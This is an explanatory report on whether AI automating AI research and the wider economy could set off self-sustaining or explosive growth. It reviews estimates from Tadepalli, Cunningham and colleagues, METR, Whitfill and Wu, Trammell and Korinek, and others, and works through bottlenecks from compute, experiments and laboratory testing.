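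One of those three is far below the rest, at 9 percent growth a year. It includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training. Dropping it and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.26, so the central estimate depends noticeably on one disputed number.

The capability return is harder to calculate because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software rather than more training compute. He converts a longer horizon into a share of tasks by looking at how research work is spread over short and long tasks. In his fit, each doubling of the horizon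 lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

That figure is less certain to be above 1 than its size suggests. The fit relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Fitting to tasks of one hour or more would reduce the return to about 1.4, and also lowering σ to 0.3 would reduce it to about 0.8. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Once growth in training compute is included, the central values imply that AI takes over more than 90 percent of the remaining human work in AI research every year. After two such years, people would have under 1 percent of their original work left, which looks too fast given how far agents still fall short on real tasks.

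Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so the loop accelerates | 49 percent |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37 percent |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7 percent |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7 percent |

The 95 percent intervals are wide, 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges he chose. The result is more useful for deciding what to measure. Efficiency grows more slowly than capability in 80 percent of the simulations. The loop accelerates in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

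His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and that need could stop the loop even if both conditions hold. In the model, AI also never takes over research completely, and an AI with better judgment than any human scientist counts only as a more efficient worker. These last two simplifications could make the loop look weaker than it is.

### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's models already improve research enough to keep the loop going. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. One unit on the index is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In their data, raising a model's score by one unit through better software takes an efficiency gain of roughly 15 percent. Efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so they assume a return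 to research of 1, which means that this gain takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop sustains itself if a model that scores one unit higher makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

The paper includes a rough calculation of the actual effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher, and more recently Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 units is about 9 percent per unit. Reaching 15 percent per unit would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

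Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People judge their own productivity poorly, and doing their own tasks faster raises research output by less than the speedup, because research also needs other inputs. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per unit.

The loop could also be closer to the threshold than 9 and 15 suggest, because an average over 16 units hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight units, the effect there would have been about 17 percent per unit. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising. They note that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, against 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing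 power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists one estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and an effect of 9 percent would exceed it. But research inputs have probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the threshold again. The data therefore suggest, though not strongly, that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself.

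### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

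Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

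METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of it. On that guess, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

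With λ at 1 and σ at 0.61, the pace of research can double once AI can do only 24 percent of the tasks, if AI labor is plentiful. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Future progress depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than on observations. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating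 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Davidson, who estimated the range of 1 to 4 with Eth, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the assessment greatly shortened his estimate of the time until AI can do all AI research. It only moderately raised his expectation that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed computing power. More capable models have supplied much more research labor than he expected, and a twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of experiments doesn't cancel such gains from the start, though it still could later.

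### Why the three answers differ

| | Tadepalli | Cunningham and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the loop keep accelerating in the long run? | Do today's capability gains raise research productivity enough to sustain it? | How much faster is one company improving its models? |
| Chips and human staff | Fixed | Fixed | Growing |
| Main evidence | Trends mostly from before agents did much research | Gains from early 2025 to mid-2026 | Progress since October 2025 |
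| Answer | About as likely as not in simulations | Not yet: 9 percent against a threshold of 15 | About twice as fast |

All three answers can be right. In the earlier example, a single tenfold rise in research effort made growth ten times as fast, but the gain then faded. An evaluator measuring growth in the first year would have correctly found a large acceleration. METR's doubling could likewise be the start of a self-sustaining loop or a large one-time gain from handing routine work to agents. A second doubling without a matching increase in chips and staff would be much stronger evidence for the loop than the first.

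Even steady progress in software can end in such a one-time gain. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt in which AI improves only some of the algorithms a model needs. If two processes each take half the computing power and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other. AI may be best at improving code that a computer can quickly test, and such code can already be close to its limit. For example, a program that uses chips at 50 percent of their potential can become at most twice as fast.

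### Growth outside AI research

Faster AI progress raises growth in the rest of the economy only if the new models are also better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities. An AI could become superb at making training runs cheaper but remain mediocre at managing a building site, perhaps because good data on building sites are scarce. Benchmark scores would then rise faster with little effect on GDP.

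They expect a narrow acceleration first, in areas such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress could then spread to other areas if, for example, AI researchers discovered how models could learn new jobs from very few examples. But the benchmark scores used to detect a narrow acceleration don't measure whether it has spread.

In other sciences, as in the production of goods and services, growth depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks. When AI labor is plentiful, the steady growth of ideas is

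yearly reduction in the human share of research tasks ÷ ((1 − σ) × β)

with λ at 1. Suppose σ is 0.61, β is 3 and AI takes over 1.7 percent of the remaining research tasks a year, the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for past automation in the whole economy. Ideas then grow about 1.5 percent a year. For 23 percent growth, AI would have to take over about 24 percent of the remaining tasks every year. In AI research, according to Tadepalli's central figures, software progress alone removes about two thirds of them a year. Sciences that rely on laboratory work and clinical trials will probably be slower than that, but even a rate well below the one for AI research could raise growth far above its historical pace.

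## Checking the other inputs that research needs

Besides researchers, research needs chips, microscopes, chemicals, patients and time. If those stay scarce, adding a million AI researchers may mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. How much this matters varies by field, but you can check it roughly with little more than the field's budget.

### A test for any field

The first step is to list every input that research in the field uses and find each one's share of spending. A laboratory that spends well divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of spending then equals the percentage gain in research effort from one percent more of that input. If thinking takes 60 percent of the budget, 10 percent more thinking yields about 6 percent more research effort.

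Then suppose that only thinking becomes abundant. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a formula for such cases. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, though both worked with Aghion on the model of automated tasks.) It assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money between tasks. If tasks that took up a share s of the budget become x times as productive, the pace of research multiplies by

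(s × x^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1 and x is unlimited, this becomes (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)), the same ceiling as for an economy whose displaced workers can move freely. The laboratory can move money instead of workers, using whatever it saves on thinking to buy more equipment.

People account for about two thirds of research and development spending in the US and other rich countries, and equipment, materials and buildings for the rest. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives these ceilings:

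| What becomes unlimited | Share of the budget | Ceiling on the pace of research | Ceiling if the supply of everything else is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 17 percent | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Everything machines do now, or half of what people do | 33 percent | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Nine tenths of what people do | 60 percent | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Everything people do | 67 percent | 9 | 3 |
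| Nearly all the inputs | 95 percent | 400 | 20 |

The last column is more realistic when every laboratory in a field wants more microscopes or trial patients at the same time.

Benjamin Jones also calculates that research would speed up 225-fold if AI took over 90 percent of human research tasks and everything that machines do became infinitely productive too. The table gives 6.25 for the same 90 percent because that figure is for equipment that doesn't improve. He acknowledges that such multiples are harder to reach if telescopes and centrifuges don't improve along with AI.

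The value of 0.5 for σ comes from his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found roughly that value for the median of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But the study compared teams of different people, not laboratories with different machines, so it's indirect evidence on how well thinking can replace equipment. Free and unlimited human work speeds research up at most 4.8-fold if σ is 0.3, and at most about 17-fold if it's 0.61.

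Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. By the table's figures, unlimited thinking would fall just short of that in a typical field, and the Baumol effect would reduce the gain further in the wider economy. Much smaller gains would still matter. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would multiply living standards nearly 50-fold over 150 years, instead of about 15-fold.

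A budget doesn't show waiting time, so the list of inputs should include how long each step takes. Suppose a project takes ten years, two of them spent thinking. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would still take eight years, even if the other steps cost very little. The laboratory could run more projects at once, which would produce more discoveries per year, but each one wouldn't arrive much sooner.

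### Experimental compute in AI research

The main input to AI research besides people is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to the final training of models it released.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers and experimental compute substitute for each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During this period, researchers' pay rose and computing became much cheaper. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more computing power per researcher. The estimated quantity, σ, is the percentage increase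 in computing power per researcher when wages rise one percent relative to the price of computing.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers was 2.58, which makes them close substitutes. A company short of chips could then make up for it with more or better researchers, who would design their experiments more carefully.

But a trial on a small model may not show whether a method works on a large one, so informative experiments take more computing power as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version that counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run. This version gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

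The answers differ because a unit of computing got cheaper relative to wages, while a large experiment got more expensive because training runs grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing as its unit price fell, as they would if it were replacing researchers. But if the price is measured per large experiment, that growing share went to an input that was becoming more expensive, which happens when companies can't do without it.

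Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate depends on how many large experiments a company can run, which this assumption fixes, and they concede that the estimate could be "badly wrong". The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but the implications for the software loop change when σ falls below 1.

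With fixed chips and agents doing all the research, the loop sustains itself under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, the return to research has to exceed 1, as in the version without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, the return has to exceed 1 divided by labor's share of research costs. With a share of 55 percent, that is 1.8, well above Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07.
- If σ is below 1, the loop stalls unless ideas get easier to find as knowledge accumulates, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

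The 55 percent comes from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests that AI progress is roughly proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applies this formula to Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to be half of a researcher's work and nothing else got faster, research labor rose by the square root of eight, or 2.83-fold, which raises progress only 1.77-fold. Kwa thinks labor probably rose closer to 2.5-fold, because AI may write longer code than necessary and some of the extra code is barely useful.

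The next table keeps labor's initial share at 55 percent and the chips fixed, and varies σ:

| σ between research labor and experimental compute | Progress with 2.83 times the labor | Progress with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 41 |

Today's gains in research labor should speed up progress by a similar amount whatever the value of σ, unless it is close to zero. The speed-up so far is therefore weak evidence about whether a hundredfold increase in research labor would double the pace of progress or multiply it by 40.

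Later research hasn't settled the value of σ. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made the extreme assumption that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of METR's time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they found that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks by 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. Their model rules out a software loop by assumption, so it isn't evidence against one. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

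### Agents and experiments compete for chips

The chips that run AI researchers could run experiments instead. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, guesses that AI companies use only about 10 percent of their computing power for experiments, 30 percent for training and 60 percent for serving customers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who thought that ten times the computing power might make the program five times as fast. That implies an exponent of about 0.7 for compute, higher than Greenblatt's 0.45. The article concludes that "it makes sense to run zero copies" of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's.

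That conclusion holds if experiments are the only bottleneck. With Greenblatt's formula, a company may gain from running many ordinary AI researchers, depending on how much labor its chips can supply. The table assumes that the company divides a fixed number of research chips between agents and experiments in the best possible way:

| AI labor if every research chip ran agents, relative to the human staff | Best share of chips for agents | Pace of research | Pace if agents needed no chips |
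|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Equal | 10 percent | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 50 percent | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 100 times | 55 percent | 6.4 | 13 |

Once AI labor is plentiful, research moves at roughly half the pace it would if agents used no chips, because agents and experiments compete for the same supply. An estimate of AI's effect on research therefore shouldn't assign all of a company's research chips to agents and also assume that its experiments continue as before. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing power going to coding agents is consistent with this tradeoff. The share must have started below 1 percent, and the company evidently thought the agents were worth the experiments it gave up.

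When a company's researchers get faster, it has a reason to buy more chips for their experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this. Allowing for such an expansion, he attributes less than half of the company's acceleration to AI, while METR tentatively guessed 80 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments also use computing power.

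Part of this dispute is about how to divide credit between AI and the additional chips, since the chips may have been worth buying only because AI supplied more ideas to test. But the division matters for forecasts, because if the chips caused much of the acceleration, it will weaken when the company can no longer expand its computing power so quickly.

### Mathematics and biology

Pure mathematics needs little besides thinking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. The failed attempts used only computing time.

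Checking a proof is also mostly thinking, and software can do part of it. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. People's time to absorb the results remains scarce. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal.

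In biology, AI can search faster than laboratories can test. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. Together the agents ran for about 20,000 hours, as many hours as one person works in ten years of full-time employment. But CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the new system's function was still unknown in early October. Finding out what an enzyme does usually takes experiments, which more searching can't replace.

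Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. If people did guide the agents, the 21 hours understate the human work behind the result.

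In medicine, even an AI that could design a drug quickly would have to wait years for trial results. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026).

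A survey of 637 scientists in the US and the UK suggests that many already have more ideas than they can test (Codreanu et al., 2026, *AI in Science: Early Insights*). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues, who work at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

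The answers are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog doesn't prove that research is stuck. A laboratory can test more ideas than before and still have a growing backlog if it adds ideas faster than it tests them, and many of the added ideas may be poor. But if thinking were the main constraint, saving time on it should have led to more finished research rather than a longer wait for tests.

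### Getting more from each experiment

Those who expect faster progress reply that good thinking reduces the need for experiments. The model in Whitfill and Wu's paper can represent this argument. A researcher who can predict how a method will work on a large AI model from a test one thousandth the size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, but if AI improved it tenfold, that would have the same effect as ten times the experimental compute, even with σ at zero.

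Simulation has already replaced some laboratory work. Oettl (2026) notes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, cut years of bench work to seconds. Oettl expects AI to do well where there are too many possibilities to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough data or a good simulator. Choosing among the roughly 10^60 possible druglike molecules could be such a task, but it is harder to define a clear objective for choosing which disease mechanism to target. Benjamin Jones argues that AlphaFold alone has done little to speed up drug design as a whole. One possible reason, based on his formula with σ at 0.5, is that making a task that takes 5 percent of the budget free and instant speeds up the whole process by only 11 percent.

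Choosing better tests could help more, because it doesn't require any test to be faster. If one in ten drug candidates passes its trials and AI doubles that rate by picking better candidates, testing ten candidates yields two drugs on average instead of one. There is still little evidence that AI can do this. Insilico describes the rentosertib trial as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and one drug isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

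Automated laboratories could run more experiments for the same money, with robots working through the night. Once thinking costs nothing, halving the cost of everything else doubles the research a budget can buy. But robots can't make cells grow or patients recover faster, and someone has to build the laboratories first.

So far the reply has the most support in AI research, where tests run on computers. Davidson noted that a shortage of experiments hasn't cancelled the gains from more research labor there. The reply has less support in sciences that test ideas on cells and patients. An estimate for those fields should start from the low ceilings in the first table and move up only as AI shortens or replaces particular tests.

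## Letting AI output pay for more AI workers

Part of AI workers' output can pay for the chips, power and robots that more AI workers need. The speed of this reinvestment loop depends on how much a dollar of equipment produces and how long it takes to turn the proceeds into new equipment.

So far, the feedback loop from AI output to more AI workers is weak. If the 42 million effective workers in the running example raised US output by 10 percent, they would add $2.9 trillion to a GDP of $29 trillion. Investing a fifth of that would provide $580 billion a year. Trammell and Korinek put all US spending on information processing equipment in 2024 at about $500 billion, so the extra investment could roughly double that spending one time. But new AI computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while US output grows about 2 percent. Investors must therefore be paying for most of the new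 chips with money diverted from other uses. If spending on this equipment doubled every year, it would rise from 2 percent of GDP to 32 percent in four years. After that, it could grow little faster than the economy.

### When output can buy every input

Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on the idea that output can buy more labor. Once AI workers can do every job, increasing capital and labor by 10 percent raises output by 10 percent, which pays for the next 10 percent increase in both. Growth then continues even without new ideas. If ideas also improve, the same equipment produces more each year, so each round of reinvestment is proportionally larger than the last and growth accelerates.

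In their model, growth accelerates if the combined exponent of the inputs that output can buy, plus the return to research, is more than 1. They put the return to research at 0.32. Capital alone has an exponent of 0.4, so the total is 0.72, which is too low even if money could buy all the research. With both capital and AI labor, the total is 1.32. Land, or any other input that can't be manufactured, would lower the combined exponent, but growth would still accelerate as long as that exponent stayed above 0.68.

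When machines can do everything, the production function becomes very simple:

Y = BK

K now includes chips and robots as well as ordinary equipment and buildings, and B is the output that a dollar of this capital produces in a year. It follows that

growth = investment rate × B − depreciation

Growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, if people invest 20 percent of output, B is 0.4, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. These are roughly the values for today's economy, so replacing every worker with a machine might hardly speed up growth if the machines were expensive for what they produced. With 40 percent investment, a B of 1, and 10 percent depreciation, growth is 30 percent a year.

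Both of these growth rates are constant. Growth keeps accelerating only if B keeps rising, for example because chips get better or robots get cheaper. If B starts at 1 and rises 3 percent a year, annual growth rises from 30 percent to 44 percent after ten years and 62 percent after twenty.

People might respond to rapid growth by saving less, because they expect to be richer later. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving can't fall quickly enough to stop the acceleration.

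More machines could also produce only more of what people already have, which is less valuable than new kinds of goods. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection, but reply that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology.

### The cost of one more worker

B depends largely on what it costs to equip one more AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. In 2023, that much computing power cost about $15,000 per worker. If software were as efficient as the brain, saving 20 percent of output would be enough for 30 percent growth, ignoring depreciation, which corresponds to a B of 1.5.

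They leave out the cost of a robot's body, though they mention that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. The table extends their formula, in which growth is proportional to the saving rate and falls by about 0.7 percent of its value when a worker costs 1 percent more:

| Equipment for one worker | Cost | Growth if people save 20 percent | Growth if people save 40 percent |
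|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that match the brain | $15,000 | 30 percent | 60 percent |
| Chips and a robot that run nonstop and replace 4.2 people | $27,000 | 20 percent | 39 percent |
| Chips and a robot that replace one person | $115,000 | 7 percent | 14 percent |
| Chips, if the brain does ten times as much computing | $150,000 | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Depreciation would lower all of these growth rates, and chips lose value quickly. If depreciation were 30 percent a year, growth of 30 percent would require a saving rate of 40 percent even in the first row.

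Today's AI workers cost more than the first row assumes. In the running example, customers would pay $62,000 to $126,000 a year for each effective worker. This rental price includes the sellers' profits, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost of equipment, but it suggests that AI labor is still too expensive for the fastest growth in the table. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling about tenfold a year, so cost may soon stop being the obstacle for desk work. Robots contain motors, joints and metal, and there is no evidence that their price will fall nearly as fast.

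### Automating production and automating research

A country could automate its factories and offices while people still did the research, or the reverse. Trammell and Korinek find that the two cases have quite different effects.

If machines can replace people throughout production, growth rises sharply in almost any standard model, because machines can then build more machines. New ideas, even at their present pace, make that growth accelerate. In one illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

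Suppose instead that machines can build machines but people still have to provide services such as childcare. If σ is 1 in the production of consumer goods and services and the capital exponent is 0.4, 30 percent growth in capital would raise consumption by 12 percent. If σ is below 1, consumption could grow only as fast as people became more productive.

Automating only research has a smaller effect in the long run. If population grows 1 percent a year and the return to research is one third, ideas grow a third of a percent a year when people do the research. When machines do it, the rate rises to only half a percent, because ideas still get harder to find and production needs people.

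The first years could be much faster. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run 10 million virtual researchers, about the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. The extra researchers could find ways to automate production sooner, and growth would then stay high.

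Competition might limit research even if machines made it cheap. A company that invents a better product profits only until another company improves on it. If improvements came every few weeks, few inventions would earn back their cost, and investors would fund fewer of them. In some growth models, automating research therefore wouldn't raise growth at all. This objection applies less to research that governments fund, or to a company that makes tools for its own use.

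### Combining the loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the technological and economic loops in one model. AI workers improve software, chips and everything else, and the extra output pays for more computing power and research. According to the summary column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive once AI can do 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, and automating 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate.

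A simplified version of the calculation helps to explain these low numbers. If σ is 1 and AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold is

share of tasks = 1 ÷ (1 + ideas ÷ (1 − θ) + software + chips)

The 1 in the parentheses represents output spent on more AI workers. The other terms are the returns to research on general ideas, AI software and chips. With a return of one third for general ideas and a capital exponent θ of 0.4, the first two terms give a threshold of 64 percent. Adding Tadepalli's central estimate for software, 1.07, lowers it to 38 percent.

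The chip industry lowers the threshold the rest of the way, to 13 percent. Semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce, which Trammell and Korinek translate into a return of 5. They note that this assumes chipmakers gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. If the true return were 1, the threshold would be 28 percent. The low threshold therefore depends mostly on whether chips can keep improving as much for a given increase in research effort as they did under Moore's law.

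In another calculation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the result means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it. By the same simplified formula, the 5 percent automation elsewhere lowers the return that software research needs from 1 to about 0.67. The reinvestment loop could therefore sustain a software loop that would stall on its own, but not one with a return as low as 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's range.

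These results all assume a σ of 1, so tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but say that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to explode.

A near-term forecast gives reason to treat the 13 percent with caution. In the middle scenario for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues, people use AI for 12 percent of the economy's work, and GDP rises 8 percent. But using AI for a task isn't the same as handing it over completely, and if each job still needs a person, the amount of work AI does can't grow in step with the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues say the condition for self-sustaining growth with economic feedback still needs to be measured.

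Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the same loop in more detail. Computing power used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and computing power used to run AI determines how much of each task it does. Automation raises output, and part of the output goes into chips, factories and research on hardware and software. The model makes rapid expansion costly, and users can add a resource in fixed supply or limits on energy and waste heat. Trammell and Korinek say that GATE and the model behind AI 2027 both predict that AI could do nearly all research within several years, with rapid growth afterwards.

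Some of *GATE*'s assumptions favor that result. A single planner who knows how AI will develop makes all the investment decisions, while real investors have to guess. An optional version adds uncertainty, which can reduce investment. The model also ignores shortages of training data. On the other hand, it leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth. *GATE* is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but its predicted dates are only as reliable as the guess used for how much computing power full automation requires.

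### Slower growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which AI gradually automates both production and research, with σ set to 0.3. In one version, machines improve as they have across US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the other, every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth reaches 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

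Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show somewhat faster growth than the earlier results. Growth in the fast version is 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, while growth in the slow version is 2.6 percent instead of 2.5.

The fast version starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, but the US economy hasn't sustained growth anywhere near that rate. If automation at the computer industry's pace began only in 2026, the same path would lead to an explosion in the mid-2060s.

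Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last human tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Growth would then be slower than today, though in a much richer economy. If machines eventually take over everything, Y = BK applies and growth explodes. In the slow version, these outcomes look the same for the first 75 years, so decades of data wouldn't show which one the economy was heading for.

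The paper sums up the strength of its loops in a single number, Φ. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and above 1 it explodes. Φ is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one, which gives an eventual growth rate of

0.95 × 1 percent ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19 percent

with the population growing 1 percent a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give only 9 percent. The economy also approaches its eventual rate so slowly that the rate says little about this century.

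Φ may be above 1 even in the slow version. It depends on capital's long-run share of income, which the paper puts at 36 percent, but the paper's formula and listed parameters give 1 ÷ (3.46 × 0.7), or 41 percent. That would raise Φ from 0.95 to about 1.1, and growth would eventually explode. Growth over the next few decades would hardly change, because the two values take a very long time to produce noticeably different results.

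### How the pace of automation changes the result

Erdil and Besiroglu get faster growth from a similar model of tasks, partly because they assume a different pattern of automation. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines are unlimited and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over 1 percent of today's tasks every year until none are left, output grows 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the year when the human share of tasks falls from 50 to 49 percent, and 23 percent in the year when it falls from 10 to 9 percent. If AI instead takes over a constant percentage of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth is constant.

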